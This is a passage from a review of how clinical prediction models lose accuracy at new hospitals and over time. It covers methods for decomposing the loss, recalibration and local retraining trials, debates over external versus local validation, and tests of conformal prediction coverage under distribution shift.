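The error rises by 5.2 points from the top left to the bottom right. If the patient mix changes first, it adds 3.0 points and the worse error rates add 2.2. If the error rates change first, they add 1.6 points and the mix adds 3.6. Patient mix therefore explains 58% or 69% of the rise, depending on the order, and both calculations are correct.

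The share of inpatients rose by 30 percentage points, and the gap in error rate between inpatients and outpatients grew from 10 points to 12. The 0.6-point disagreement is the 2-point increase in the gap multiplied by the 30-point rise in the share of inpatients. Neither change alone would have produced it, so assigning it to one cause is a convention.

One convention is to average each change's contribution over all possible orders, which gives the Shapley value from game theory. Here it assigns 3.3 points to patient mix and 1.9 to the error rates. The result does not depend on the order, but it still depends on which changes the researcher chose to consider.

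### Methods for dividing a loss

Real models have many inputs, so researchers can't simply list the groups of patients. Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023), in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, start from the observation that the relationship between inputs and outcome is comparable only for types of patient who occur at both sites. Their method therefore constructs a shared population that gives the most weight to patients who are common at both:

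1. Train a classifier to distinguish the old site's patients from the new site's.
2. Give more weight to the patients it finds hard to place, which approximates the shared population.
3. Compare the model's error on the old site's patients before and after weighting. The difference comes from a larger share of difficult but familiar patients.
4. Compare the errors of the two weighted groups. They have the same inputs, so the difference comes from a change in P(Y | X).
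5. Compare the weighted and unweighted errors at the new site. This difference comes from patients who were rare or absent in training.

In the inpatient example, the shared population has 44% inpatients, and the three parts are 1.4, 1.9 and 1.9 points. The first and third parts both concern patient mix and add up to 3.3 points, about the same as the Shapley average.

The three parts suggest different repairs. Cai and colleagues tested this on American census data, with a model that predicts whether a person has a job. When the training data covered only people aged 25 or under, most of the performance loss came from unfamiliar people, and new data from all ages raised accuracy in the general population from 66% to 73%. When young people were overrepresented, the part due to familiar but difficult cases was larger, and reweighting the existing data was enough to raise accuracy from 69% to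 80%. They cite the Epic sepsis model as motivation but did not apply the method to any clinical model.

*Why did the Model Fail?* (Zhang, Singh and colleagues, 2022) divides the performance loss more finely. The method requires a causal graph, a diagram of which variables affect which others. The graph splits the joint distribution into one factor per variable, such as the distribution of age or the distribution of vital signs given age. The method estimates the model's performance with each combination of factors switched from the old site to the new one. It then assigns each factor its Shapley value, which is the average change in performance from switching that factor, taken over every order in which the factors could be switched.

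The causal graph is necessary because the size of a performance loss doesn't reveal its cause. Zhang and colleagues consider a model that predicts Y as φX, where φ is a fixed number. In one version, X causes Y and the average of X changes from μ₁ to μ₂. In the other, Y causes X and the average of Y changes from μ₁ to μ₂. The average squared error changes by (1 − φ)²(μ₂² − μ₁²) in both versions, although the underlying shifts differ. The researchers add that observational data alone generally cannot establish the direction of cause.

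### Results on clinical data

Zhang and colleagues trained a model to predict death in intensive care at four Midwestern hospitals and tested it at four in the American South, using only 250 Southern records. The Brier score worsened by 0.0366, and the change in patients' ages accounted for 0.0108 of this, or 29.5%. The researchers had created part of the age difference by removing some older patients from the Midwestern data, because earlier work had found little performance loss between such sites. The experiment therefore tests whether the method can detect a known change, and is little evidence of why real intensive care models fail. Adding older Midwestern patients to the training data reduced the loss by 36.6% and worked better than retraining on the 250 Southern records or on both regions combined.

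*A hierarchical decomposition for explaining ML performance discrepancies* (Feng, Singh and colleagues, 2024) examines a readmission model at a large safety-net hospital. The model's accuracy was 70% for patients in general and 53% for patients with heart failure. Most of this drop came from covariate shift. The method changes demographics first, then diagnoses, then the outcome, so a different order could give somewhat different shares of the drop.

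Nearly every input differed between the two groups, so comparing averages would not have helped the hospital. When the researchers measured each input's effect on the loss, two diagnoses stood out: drug-induced or toxic conditions, and mental or substance use disorders in remission. Clinicians at the hospital found this plausible, since over 80% of its heart failure patients reported current or past substance use. The researchers suggest that fixing the problem may require changes to hospital operations as well as to the model.

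The most instructive clinical result, which concerns an error in data preparation, comes from *Who experiences large model decay and why?* (Singh, Xia and colleagues, 2025). The study moved a readmission model from an academic hospital to a safety-net hospital, and the model's average accuracy fell by 6.1%. The method uses hypothesis tests to look for groups of patients with large losses in accuracy, and then for inputs that could explain those losses. It found both covariate shift and outcome shift (the paper's term for a change in P(Y | X)). Accuracy fell by 15.4% in one group, which made up 41.8% of the new hospital's patients.

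The number of emergency department visits was the leading explanation for both shifts. Singh and colleagues suspected that this input had different meanings at the two hospitals, and found that the hospitals had extracted it from their records in different ways. After they corrected this, the test for covariate shift was no longer significant. The covariate shift detected earlier was therefore at least partly a data-processing fault, although this result does not prove that the loss in performance disappeared. Retraining the model might have hidden the fault without fixing it.

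Outcomes can be missing as well as inputs. For example, a troponin level exists only for patients whose doctors ordered the test. *Beyond the Training Distribution* (2026) separates this selection from covariate shift. It estimates the error of models trained at one hospital in eICU, a collection of American intensive care records, when they are applied at three others. For low blood oxygen, the balance between the two causes varied by hospital. Covariate shift accounted for most of the adjustment to the estimated error at one hospital, while at the other two, allowing for which patients had the test also changed the estimate.

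These methods are harder to interpret on images. Zhang and colleagues tested tumour detectors on microscope slides from five hospitals and attributed most of the loss in accuracy to a change in P(X). The calculation assumes that every kind of image at the new hospital also occurs at the old one. If a classifier can identify the hospital from almost any image, as with the chest X-rays, the hospitals have hardly any kinds of image in common on which to compare P(Y | X). Zhang and colleagues therefore used a summary of each image, computed by a network trained on ordinary photographs, and the split between P(X) and P(Y | X) depends on that summary.

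Cai and colleagues used satellite images to show how much the type of shift blamed for a failure can depend on the summary. They compared an ordinary network with one trained to make its internal summaries of old and new images indistinguishable. The second network lost less accuracy through changes in the summaries but more through changes in how the outcome relates to the summary, and it was no more accurate on the new images.

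### Variables that nobody recorded

In all these methods, "the inputs" means the recorded inputs. Suppose that the patients in the inpatient example also differ in severity, which the record omits. At both hospitals, the model's error is 9% for stable inpatients, 18% for unstable inpatients, 1% for stable outpatients and 4% for unstable outpatients. At the old hospital, a third of each group is unstable, so the error is 12% for inpatients and 2% for outpatients, as before. At the new hospital, two thirds of each group are unstable, so the errors are 15% and 3%.

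If the record included severity, the whole 5.2-point rise would be attributed to a change in patient mix. Without severity, the methods above attribute 1.6 to 2.2 points to a change in the relationship between inputs and outcome, although the model is just as accurate as before for every type of patient. More data from either hospital would not correct this error.

Cai and colleagues produced the same effect with real data. They left education out of their employment model, trained it in West Virginia and tested it in Maryland, where people tend to have more education. Accuracy fell from 70% to 61%, and the method attributed much of the loss to a change in P(Y | X). Adding education to the inputs raised accuracy in Maryland to 70%. The researchers knew which variable to add because they had removed it, but a hospital would have to guess. Adding a variable may still cost less than collecting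 enough new outcomes to retrain the model.

Feng and colleagues note that measurement error and different outcome definitions can also make P(Y | X) appear to change. Butler and colleagues add selection, since a hospital may record only some of its patients. *Prediction of Survival Outcomes under Clinical Presence Shift* (2025) describes how changes in when staff measure things, and in what they measure, can appear as both covariate and concept shift even when the patients and their risks are the same. For example, a ward might move its blood tests from 4 am to 8 am.

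Several classifications in the table of cases are therefore provisional. The Swiss patients died half as often as British patients with similar 4C scores, which looks like concept shift. But they may have been less ill in ways the score does not include, and part of the difference would then be covariate shift if the model included those factors. The fall in risk at each EuroSCORE value is ambiguous for the same reason, because surgeons may have chosen healthier patients among those with a given score.

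Recording more variables helps only up to a point, because each one leaves fewer closely matching patients to compare.

The omission also affects any guarantee that assumes covariate shift. An analyst who reweighted the old hospital's patients so that 60% were inpatients, as at the new hospital, would predict an error of 8.0%, but the actual error is 10.2%.

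## Trials of recalibration, local retraining and repeated validation

A hospital often can't establish why a model fails on its patients, but it may be able to repair the model if it knows those patients' outcomes. Changing more of the model can correct more kinds of error but requires data from more local patients, and with too few patients it can make the model worse.

### Four sizes of repair

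A logistic regression gives each patient the log-odds Z = α + β₁x₁ + … + βₚxₚ, where the x's are the patient's p inputs. Vergouwe, Nieboer and colleagues (2017), in *A closed testing procedure to select an appropriate method*, describe the first three repairs in the table. The fourth is to build a new model from scratch.

| Repair | New log-odds | Numbers to estimate | What it can correct |
|---|---|---|---|
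| Reset the intercept | a + Z | 1 | Risks too high or too low overall |
| Refit intercept and slope | a + bZ | 2 | Also risks that are too extreme or not extreme enough |
| Refit all coefficients | a + b₁x₁ + … + bₚxₚ | p + 1 | Also inputs whose effects differ from before |
| Train anew | Any formula, any inputs | Often many | Also inputs missing from the original model |

The first two repairs are forms of recalibration. They work for any model that outputs a probability p, because Z is then ln(p/(1 − p)). They do not change how patients are ranked (as long as b is positive), so the AUROC stays the same. Only the last two repairs can improve the ranking.

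Vergouwe and colleagues give the example of a model that estimates the chance that a prostate cancer is indolent, meaning unlikely to cause harm. Its developers used data from 409 patients at two hospitals, 20% of whom had indolent cancer. Among 278 Rotterdam men who had taken part in a screening trial, 49% had it. The calibration slope in the Rotterdam group was 1.01, almost ideal, but the intercept was off by 2.58. Adding 2.58 to the log-odds multiplies the odds by 13, so a predicted risk of 10% becomes 59%. Correcting for the difference in prevalence multiplies the odds by only about 4, so something else must have differed between the two groups. Resetting the intercept corrected the risks without anyone having to identify that other difference.

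Refitting all seven coefficients on the same men did not help. The AUROC stayed at 0.75, and the calibration slope, corrected for overfitting by bootstrapping, fell to 0.86. With only the first 100 men, the slope was 0.76.

### An intercept reset in Kawasaki disease

Kawasaki disease inflames the blood vessels, mostly in children under five, and can cause aneurysms in the arteries of the heart. In *Development and validation of an interpretable machine learning model*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a model to predict the larger aneurysms from seven routine measurements. Of the 1,635 children in the training data, all from a hospital in Suzhou, only 39 (2.4%) had a larger aneurysm, so the researchers used oversampling to raise the share to 49%.

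They then tested the model on 443 children at a hospital in Fuzhou, of whom 43 (9.7%) had a larger aneurysm. The model predicted about 205. The researchers reset the intercept and checked it on the same 443 children, so the predicted number automatically fell to 43. The AUROC stayed at 0.689 and the calibration slope near 0.7, and predictions above 20% were still too high. The Brier score improved from 0.241 to 0.089, but giving every child the average risk of 9.7% would have scored 0.088.

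Oversampling explains the miscalibration in Fuzhou better than the higher incidence there, the cause Zhang and colleagues give. Higher incidence alone should make a transferred model predict too few cases, but this one predicted too many. A model trained on data in which half of the children have aneurysms will predict far too many anywhere, and this one made the same error in Suzhou, where Zhang and colleagues do blame oversampling. If they had corrected the model for Suzhou before moving it, it would probably have underestimated risk in Fuzhou, so each hospital needed its own intercept.

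### Choosing the size of the repair

Vergouwe and colleagues propose a sequence of tests that compares a full refit first with the original model, then with an intercept reset, and then with a refit of only the intercept and slope. The hospital adopts the first of these simpler options that the full refit is not significantly better than, or the full refit if it is better than all three. Each test measures how much more probable the full refit makes the observed outcomes, allowing for its extra coefficients. In the prostate example, the full refit had seven more coefficients than the intercept reset and improved the fit by 7.3 on the test's scale. Chance alone would give 7 on average, so the procedure selected the intercept reset.

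A model does not always need a new intercept when the outcome rate differs. Vergouwe and colleagues took a model of death within six months of a brain injury, developed in trials in which 24% of patients died, and applied it to 822 patients in a European survey, of whom 34% died. The intercept was almost exactly right (−0.01), so the model's inputs had already accounted for the higher risk. The slope was 1.25, which means that the predictions were not extreme enough. The procedure selected a full refit, but this raised the AUROC only from 0.84 to 0.85. In a large sample, a statistically significant improvement can be too small to matter to a clinician.

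The test needs a regression model, because a random forest has no coefficients to compare. Davis, Greevy and colleagues (2019), in *A nonparametric updating method to correct clinical prediction model drift*, developed a version that works for any type of model. In simulations, it mostly recommended the repair that theory would suggest for each kind of shift:

- no update when nothing had changed
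- no update or a modest recalibration after a change in case mix
- a new intercept after a change in the outcome rate
- a refit after a change in how the inputs relate to the outcome

On data from real admissions to veterans' hospitals, the test sometimes selected a simpler model update when few new patients were available, although later results supported a more complex one.

### Updating the same model again and again

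Most hospitals would need to update their models repeatedly as patients and care change. Schnellinger, Yang and Kimmel (2021), in *Comparison of dynamic updating strategies for clinical prediction models*, compared five updating policies for a model that predicts death within a year of a lung transplant. They built the model on 2,853 American patients from 2007 to 2009, of whom 17.8% died, and tracked its performance in 10,948 patients from 2010 to 2015, of whom 13.2% died. The table shows the results when each policy could change the model every three months, using only data from the latest three months.

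| Policy | AUROC | Calibration slope | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never update | 0.603 | 0.79 | 0.118 |
| Reset the intercept | 0.605 | 0.76 | 0.113 |
| Refit intercept and slope | 0.601 | 0.77 | 0.113 |
| Vergouwe and colleagues' tests | 0.575 | 0.12 | 0.116 |
| Refit all coefficients | 0.570 | 0.02 | 0.118 |

Refitting the whole model each quarter ranked patients less accurately than leaving the old model unchanged, and the refitted model's predicted risks had almost no relation to patients' actual risks. An average quarter had 456 patients and 60 deaths, or four deaths for each of the 15 parameters being estimated. Using tests to decide when to update did only slightly better. The tests led to updates in 12 of the 24 quarters, including five full refits, and a bad refit probably made another update more likely the next quarter.

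Performance fell less when each quarterly refit used more data. With two years of patients per refit, the AUROC was 0.602, the slope 0.76 and the Brier score 0.113, about as good as resetting the intercept. According to the paper's abstract, more frequent updating improved performance under every policy, but in its results, more frequent full refits made performance worse.

The study also gave every policy an advantage that a hospital would not have. It updated the model on one quarter's patients and tested it on the next quarter's. In practice, the update would lag by at least 12 months, because the outcome was survival at one year.

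In *Comparison of Prediction Model Performance Updating Protocols* (2020), Davis, Greevy and colleagues compared their own test for choosing model updates with never updating and with a full refit every year. The test mostly recommended occasional recalibration, and models updated this way made better calibrated predictions than under either fixed policy. Logistic regressions, random forests and neural networks needed updates of different sizes at different times, so a hospital that runs several models could not use one schedule for all of them.

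To help decide when to update a model, the same group developed a system for detecting calibration drift, described in *Detection of Calibration Drift in Clinical Prediction Models to Inform Model Updating* (Davis, Greevy and colleagues, 2020). The system continuously compares predictions with incoming outcomes and alerts the hospital's technical staff when performance deteriorates (Vanderbilt University Medical Center, 2020). A later study, summarised in *Comparison of Methods for Incorporating Related Data When Developing Clinical Prediction Models*, followed a model of kidney injury after a heart catheter procedure for six years. The monitored model was retrained once and recalibrated twice, and was better calibrated than the alternatives, while the original model came to overestimate risk.

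Frequent retraining can work well when outcomes are plentiful and arrive quickly. *Optimising Retraining Frequency for a Paediatric Emergency Department Admission Prediction Model* simulated several retraining schedules for a model that predicts whether a child in the emergency department will be admitted, which staff usually know within hours. Without retraining, the AUROC fell from 0.852 in 2019 to 0.799 in 2024, and the paper's measure of calibration error rose from 2.7 to 10.6. This is one of the few long series in which an unchanged model's AUROC clearly fell. With weekly retraining, the AUROC in 2024 was 0.838 and the calibration error 1.8. Monthly retraining was not significantly worse than weekly.

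Updating also helped with slower outcomes. Tanner (2024) followed a model of five-year survival in cystic fibrosis for ten years under two updating procedures, one that considered an update whenever new data arrived and one that waited for performance to decline. Both gave better calibration and discrimination overall than no updating. *Continual updating and monitoring of clinical prediction models* reports that the developers of QRISK, the British cardiovascular model, update it every year. The paper favours updating over building a new model because updating keeps the information from earlier patients. *Development and validation of self-monitoring auto-updating prognostic models of survival* describes COVID-19 models that check their own performance and update themselves, and notes that they need dedicated data feeds, retraining software and staff to oversee both.

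### Training on many hospitals at once

Developers can also try to prevent the loss of performance by training on data from several hospitals. If a shortcut predicts the outcome at only one of them, the model should rely on it less. The evidence that this helps is mixed. Pooling two hospitals raised the pneumonia network's AUROC in Indiana, but pooling trials did not help the schizophrenia models, and in radiology Yu and colleagues found no significant link between the number of contributing institutions and the loss. Pooling can also create a shortcut if the outcome is much more common at one hospital than at another, as in the X-ray experiments.

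Van Calster and colleagues recommend developing models at several sites, standardising how those sites define and measure the inputs, and considering the type of centre as an input. A model could then give a patient at a specialist cancer centre a higher baseline risk than a similar patient elsewhere. Including the type of centre helps at a new hospital only if the training data cover hospitals of that type.

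Testing a model at many hospitals also supports a modest guarantee about its performance at the next one. If a developer tests a fixed model at 19 hospitals and a twentieth is exchangeable with them, the chance that the twentieth has the worst result is one in 20. But hospitals that share data for research are rarely a random sample, so the twentieth may not be exchangeable with the rest.

### Recurring local validation or external validation

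Youssef, Pencina and colleagues (2023), in *External validation of AI models in health should be replaced*, argue that a hospital should test a model on its own patients before using it and at regular intervals afterwards. They want this to replace external validation as the standard test before deployment, for several reasons:

- Researchers usually choose external data sets because they are available, not because they resemble the patients on whom hospitals will use the model.
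- Many models use inputs that describe how a hospital works, not only the patient's biology. If a readmission model performed equally well in Palo Alto, Durham and Mumbai, they write, one would have to ask how that was possible.
- A model's usefulness depends on what local staff do with its output, which a test on another hospital's records can't measure.
- Companies sell one model to many hospitals, and a test on a few data sets says little about the rest.

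In their procedure, the hospital first tests the model on its past records. It then runs the model in silent mode, recording predictions without showing them to staff, and compares them with actual outcomes. It adjusts the model using data from the silent period and repeats the test for as long as the model is in use. They cite Epic's decision to adapt its sepsis model to each hospital as a sign that the field is already moving this way.

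Other researchers want to keep external validation and add to it. *From bedside to bench* calls it essential for any tool used outside the setting where it was developed, because it shows whether the relationship between inputs and outcome holds elsewhere. The paper also says that external validation must be repeated as populations and care change. *Bridging the Artificial Intelligence Translation Gap in Perioperative Pulmonary and Respiratory Complications* proposes matching validation to the model's intended use. A model for one institution may need only internal and local temporal validation, followed by a silent trial, while a model intended for wider use also needs testing at other institutions.

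The strongest practical objection to relying on local tests alone is that small hospitals may have too few patients. A hospital where 2% of patients have the outcome would need 5,000 to 10,000 patients for each test to reach the recommended minimum of 100 to 200 patients with the outcome. Youssef and colleagues say that even small amounts of local data can be valuable for adapting a model, but the lung transplant study suggests that this is true only for resetting an intercept, not for refitting every coefficient. *Strategies for Embedding Prediction Models in Clinical Decision‑Making Workflows* adds that many health systems lack the infrastructure and expertise for routine monitoring.

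External tests also give a hospital evidence about a model before it buys one. Several of the early COVID-19 models ranked patients poorly wherever researchers tested them, and without published external tests each hospital would have had to discover this for itself. Still, Youssef and colleagues are right that no external test can replace a local one, and Van Calster and colleagues also recommend a local validation before use. The two sides therefore disagree mainly about whether a hospital can skip the external evidence, and a small hospital probably cannot.

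A local test on last quarter's patients supports a statistical bound on a model's performance next quarter only if little changes in between. Repeating the test shortens the period over which this assumption has to hold, but does not remove it.

### When a model changes its own data

Once staff act on a model's predictions, the recorded outcomes no longer show what would have happened without the model. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 patients would deteriorate without any alerts. A model with 60% sensitivity and 90% specificity flags 150 patients, including 60 of those 100. Staff treat everyone it flags, and the treatment prevents half of the 60 deteriorations.

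| | Without treatment prompted by alerts | With it |
|---|---|---|
| Patients who deteriorate | 100 | 70 |
| Flagged patients who deteriorate | 60 of 150 | 30 of 150 |
| PPV | 40% | 20% |
| Sensitivity | 60% | 43% |

The model is as good as before and has spared 30 patients from deterioration, but it would appear much worse in an audit. Recalibrating it to the new outcomes would lower the flagged group's predicted risk from about 40% to about 20%. If the alert threshold were 30%, the alerts would stop, 30 patients would again deteriorate, and the next recalibration would raise the predicted risk back to about 40%.

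ACP Internist's *AI predictive models shown to be potentially unreliable over time* (2023) describes a simulation, using data from 130,000 critical care admissions, of how using a prediction model can affect models trained later. In one scenario, a hospital used a model that predicted death in intensive care, then retrained it on the patients it had affected. In another, a hospital used a model that predicted kidney injury and later built a new model to predict death, with training data that already reflected the first model's effects. One of the researchers explains in University of Michigan's *What's the impact of predictive AI in the health care setting?* that the problem begins when relationships altered by a model's use enter the medical record. The second scenario is harder for a hospital to notice, because the team building the new model may not know that the old one influenced the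 data.

A harmful model can also appear to work well. If a model predicts a poor outcome for certain cancer patients and doctors therefore withhold a treatment that would have helped, the patients die early, as predicted, and the AUROC stays high or even rises. So the AUROC, whether good or poor, is not reliable evidence about a model that is already guiding treatment.

Feng, Subbaswamy and colleagues examine how to monitor a model when its predictions change the care patients receive, using the example of a model that predicts readmission and prompts extra care after discharge. Ignoring the effect of that care can bias the evaluation, so the hospital at least needs to record which patients triggered an alert and what staff did about it. A silent period avoids the problem entirely, but only before the model goes live. Afterwards, a hospital could withhold alerts for a small random group of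 patients to see what happens without the model, though this is hard to justify if the alerts are known to save lives. Developers can also build models that estimate a patient's risk under a specified treatment, but this requires data on past treatments and assumptions about why doctors chose them.

### What regulators ask for

*Towards a Post-Market Monitoring Framework for Machine Learning-based Medical Devices* (2023) notes that the US Food and Drug Administration's quality rules for all medical devices require manufacturers to monitor whether a device still conforms to its specifications. Since the end of 2022, US law has also let a manufacturer submit a predetermined change control plan with its application. The plan describes the updates the manufacturer expects to make, such as retraining on new data, and how it will test them. The manufacturer can then make those updates without a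 new application.

*Strategies for Embedding Prediction Models in Clinical Decision‑Making Workflows* reports that the FDA and European authorities stress continuing monitoring but do not specify how to detect a fall in performance. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* cites a review in which only 9% of AI health tools registered with the FDA had a plan for surveillance after deployment.

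Proposals for stricter rules continue. In May 2026, Fang, Cheuy and colleagues, in *Operationalizing Real-Time Monitoring of Clinical AI*, urged policymakers to consider requiring vendors to monitor their products after deployment. A proposal from the Paragon Health Institute, an American think tank, would have devices retested progressively less often as long as their outputs stay stable. Pencina, who joined Youssef in arguing for recurring local validation, co-wrote the proposal.

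## Tests of statistical guarantees on data from new hospitals and later years

Researchers have also tested the statistical guarantees that come with some models by computing a guarantee at one hospital and checking it at another. Guarantees from conformal prediction, which gives a set of possible diagnoses instead of a single one, are the easiest to check, because anyone who knows the patients' outcomes can calculate the coverage, or the share of patients whose set contains the true diagnosis.

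### How conformal prediction builds a set

Hasan, Nayeem and Alghamdi (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware AI-Assisted Diabetic Retinopathy Grading from Fundus Images with Ordinal Conformal Prediction*, applied the method to diabetic eye disease, which doctors grade in five steps from none to proliferative. They trained networks on 2,930 retinal photographs from an Indian eye hospital and set aside 366 others for calibration. With a tolerated error rate of 10%, the simplest version of the procedure is:

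1. For each calibration photograph, compute a score, which is 1 minus the probability that the network gives to the true grade.
2. Sort the n scores and take the k-th smallest as the threshold, where k is (n + 1) × 0.9, rounded up. Here 367 × 0.9 = 330.3, so the threshold is the 331st score.
3. For a new photograph, compute the score of every grade and keep the grades that score no higher than the threshold.

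Suppose the threshold is 0.75, and the network gives a new photograph probabilities of 2%, 8%, 55%, 30% and 5% for the five grades. The scores are 0.98, 0.92, 0.45, 0.70 and 0.95, so the set contains the third and fourth grades, moderate and severe. If the new photograph is exchangeable with the calibration photographs, the set contains its true grade with probability 331/367, or just over 90%.

If k is larger than n, there is no threshold, and the set has to include every diagnosis. A 90% target therefore needs at least 9 calibration patients, a 95% target at least 19 and a 99.9% target at least 999. The 90% target is an average over all the calibration groups a hospital might have drawn. Coverage among future patients from the same distribution will usually be between 88% and 92% after calibration on 1,000 patients, but could easily be anywhere from 82% to 96% after calibration on 60.

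### Prostate biopsies on another scanner

Olsson, Kartasalo and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating diagnostic uncertainty in artificial intelligence assisted pathology using conformal prediction*, tested conformal prediction on a system that looks for cancer in prostate biopsies from a Stockholm screening trial. They calibrated it separately on benign biopsies and biopsies with cancer. On 794 new biopsies from the same laboratory and scanners, with a tolerated error rate of 0.1%, only one prediction set left out the true diagnosis, compared with 14 errors by the system without conformal prediction. But 22% of the sets contained both "benign" and "cancer", so a pathologist has to decide those cases.

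The study could not strictly guarantee the 0.1%, because the rule above requires 999 calibration biopsies of each kind and it had 471 benign ones and 366 with cancer. Those numbers support at most about 99.8% for benign biopsies and 99.7% for those with cancer. The single error in 794 is still a good result.

The researchers then isolated the effect of the scanner using 449 slides digitised on two makes of scanner. They trained and calibrated the system on images from one make and tested it on images of the same slides from the other. The error rate stayed within the tolerated level when the scanners matched, but exceeded it at every setting on the other make. About 80% of these slides showed cancer, compared with 44% in the study's main calibration set, so separate calibration for each diagnosis seems to have controlled errors despite a large difference in prevalence, but not despite a change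 of scanner.

The error rate also exceeded the tolerated level on 330 slides from another Swedish laboratory and on 1,220 from a Norwegian hospital. Olsson and colleagues advise recalibrating in such cases but did not test whether that works. They estimated how many slides a laboratory would need for a statistical test to detect the difference: 49 for the new scanner, 10 for the Swedish laboratory and 12 for the Norwegian hospital.

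The prediction sets were useful even where the guarantee did not apply. On 179 biopsies with rare kinds of tissue, the system alone made 44 errors. With conformal prediction it made three, which is still about 17 times the tolerated rate of 0.1%. However, 80% of the sets contained both diagnoses, which would have warned the pathologist about most of these difficult cases.

### Coverage at other hospitals

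Mehrtens, Bucher and Brinker (2025), in *Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification*, trained networks to find tumours in tissue images from three medical centres. Coverage matched the target on new images from those centres but not on images from two others. It also differed from the target when they changed only the proportion of tumour images, because they had calibrated on tumour and non-tumour images together.

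Shukla, Tib and Garg (2026), in *Evaluating Conformal Reliability of Pathway-Level Transcriptomic Signatures Under Cross-Cohort Shift*, used gene activity in blood to predict death from sepsis. They had 936 patients in four groups from separate studies and treated each group in turn as the new hospital. One version of the model used 7,660 genes, and another condensed them into 50 scores for biological processes. Eniolade (2026), in *Calibration, Uncertainty Communication, and Deployment Readiness in CKD Risk Prediction*, trained five models on patients from a hospital in Vellore, India, to detect chronic kidney disease, and tested them on 97 patients in Boston.

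| Test | Target coverage | Coverage at the new site | After recalibration on local cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prostate biopsies (Olsson and colleagues) | All levels | Below target | Not tested |
| Tumour images (Mehrtens and colleagues) | A range of levels | Below target | On target |
| Retinal photographs, Messidor-2 collection (Hasan and colleagues) | 90% | 63% or 68%, depending on how they built the sets | Not tested |
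| Sepsis deaths, 7,660 genes (Shukla and colleagues) | 90% | 56% | Close to target |
| Sepsis deaths, 50 process scores (Shukla and colleagues) | 90% | 91% | Close to target |
| Kidney disease (Eniolade) | 90% | 21% to 25% | Not tested |

The kidney result is an extreme case, and Eniolade presents it as a stress test. Seven of the 24 inputs were missing for every Boston patient, so he filled them in with typical values from Vellore. In Vellore, 62.5% of patients had the disease, compared with 23.7% in Boston. The logistic regression's coverage in Boston was also 23.7%, and each prediction set contained one diagnosis. The model probably called all or nearly all of the 97 patients ill, since calling all of them ill would give the same coverage.

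The model using process scores could barely rank patients (its AUROC was 0.56), and it reached its target, with 91%, partly by returning sets that contained both death and survival, which are always correct but don't help a doctor predict the outcome. The gene model's AUROC was almost the same, 0.55, but its sets were too narrow for the new patients.

Building the sets differently can limit the loss of coverage. Hasan and colleagues compared a standard method with one that allows only neighbouring grades in a set. On a second outside collection, with a target of 95%, the standard sets contained the true grade for 75% of the photographs with severe disease, and the neighbouring-grade sets did so for 94.5%. Neither method restored the guarantee, and the sets from both contained about three of the five grades on average.

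Correcting for covariate shift did not improve coverage in a study of pancreatic cancer subtypes, *A Generalizable and Interpretable Framework for Molecular Subtype Classification*. With a target of 95%, coverage in a new group of patients was 84.7% whether or not the researchers reweighted the calibration patients to resemble the new ones. Two other procedures reached 78% and 85%. All four met a lower target of 80%.

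### What local recalibration restored

Recalibration on local cases restored coverage wherever these studies tried it. Mehrtens and colleagues needed 1,000 images from the new centres. *High performance white blood cell classification using ensemble CNNs* reports calibrating on half of 2,000 outside images of blood cells and testing on the other half. Coverage was 94.6%, 90.2% and 80.4% for targets of 95%, 90% and 80%, and the small shortfall at the 95% target is well within what chance could produce.

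These tests were easy to pass because randomly splitting one collection makes the calibration and test images exchangeable. In practice, a hospital would calibrate on this year's patients and use the prediction sets on next year's. Shukla and colleagues used the new patients' outcomes, which no hospital would have in advance. Mehrtens and colleagues point out that repeating the calibration at every site could be a heavy burden, especially if each rare disease needs its own calibration group.

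There is much less evidence on later years. *Longitudinal Digital Phenotyping of Traditional Chinese Medicine Constitution* calibrated prediction sets on health examination records from 2024 and applied them to records from 2025 and 2026. Because the later records had a different distribution, the researchers treated the results as a stress test rather than as guaranteed coverage. The clearest figures come from outside medicine. *Diagnosing Conformal Prediction Failures Under Distribution Shift* (2026) used business records from before and after the start of the COVID-19 pandemic. With a 90% target, coverage ranged from 83.6% to 99.9% on validation data from the earlier period and from 12% to 100% afterwards.

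### What an average of 90% can hide

Calibrating on patients from several hospitals might give a guarantee that holds better at new ones. You, Ou and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Missingness-Aware Conformal Prediction Under Cross-Hospital Distribution Shift*, using 106,488 intensive care records from 82 American hospitals. They trained models to predict death in hospital, calibrated them on about eight hospitals that had supplied no training data, and tested them on about 16 others. For a model made of decision trees, coverage at the new hospitals was 89.5% against a target of 90%.

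That is close to the target, but fewer than 11% of patients died, so giving every patient a set containing only "survives" would have covered at least 89%. Among patients who died, only 16.1% had sets that included death. Calibrating separately by outcome and predicted risk raised this to 90.8%, but then 63.7% of patients had sets containing both outcomes.

Pooling the hospitals can also hide errors that cancel out. If coverage is 84% at one hospital and 96% at another of the same size, the pooled figure is exactly 90%. You and colleagues compared a single threshold with separate thresholds for patients with and without a particular measurement on record. With a logistic regression, the separate thresholds brought coverage 1.9 points closer to the target when the researchers pooled the hospitals, but only about 0.45 points closer when they assessed each hospital separately. Most of the gap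 between these two figures came from errors in opposite directions that cancelled out in the pooled data.

### Confidence intervals and later results

Far more papers report a 95% confidence interval for the AUROC than a conformal guarantee, and readers often treat the interval as the range of AUROCs to expect at other hospitals. The table compares such intervals with later results at other sites. It covers the pneumonia networks of Zech and colleagues and the Epic models in the review by Patel and colleagues.

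| Model | Published interval | Source of the interval | Results elsewhere | Results inside the interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia, trained at NIH and Mount Sinai | 0.927–0.936 | The same two hospitals | 0.815 | 0 of 1 |
| Pneumonia, trained at Mount Sinai | 0.793–0.812 | Mount Sinai | 0.717, 0.756 | 0 of 2 |
| Pneumonia, trained at NIH | 0.721–0.778 | NIH | 0.695, 0.725 | 1 of 2 |
| Epic sepsis, version 1 | 0.76–0.83 | Three sites | 0.54–0.72 (pooled 0.65) | 0 of 11 |
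| Epic end-of-life care | 0.89–0.90 | Three sites | 0.71–0.82 (pooled 0.76) | 0 of 3 |
| Epic readmission | 0.73–0.74 | One site | 0.51–0.76 (pooled 0.70) | 0 of 7 |
| Epic deterioration | 0.75–0.84 | Three sites | 0.63–0.85 (pooled 0.79) | 11 of 15 |

Only 12 of the 41 later results fall inside the published interval. Some misses are unsurprising because a second test has its own sampling error. Even a repeat of the same size at the same hospital would land inside the first interval only about 83% of the time. Some of the later groups were also unusual, such as cancer patients. But the pooled pneumonia network missed by 0.116, about 25 times the half-width of its interval.

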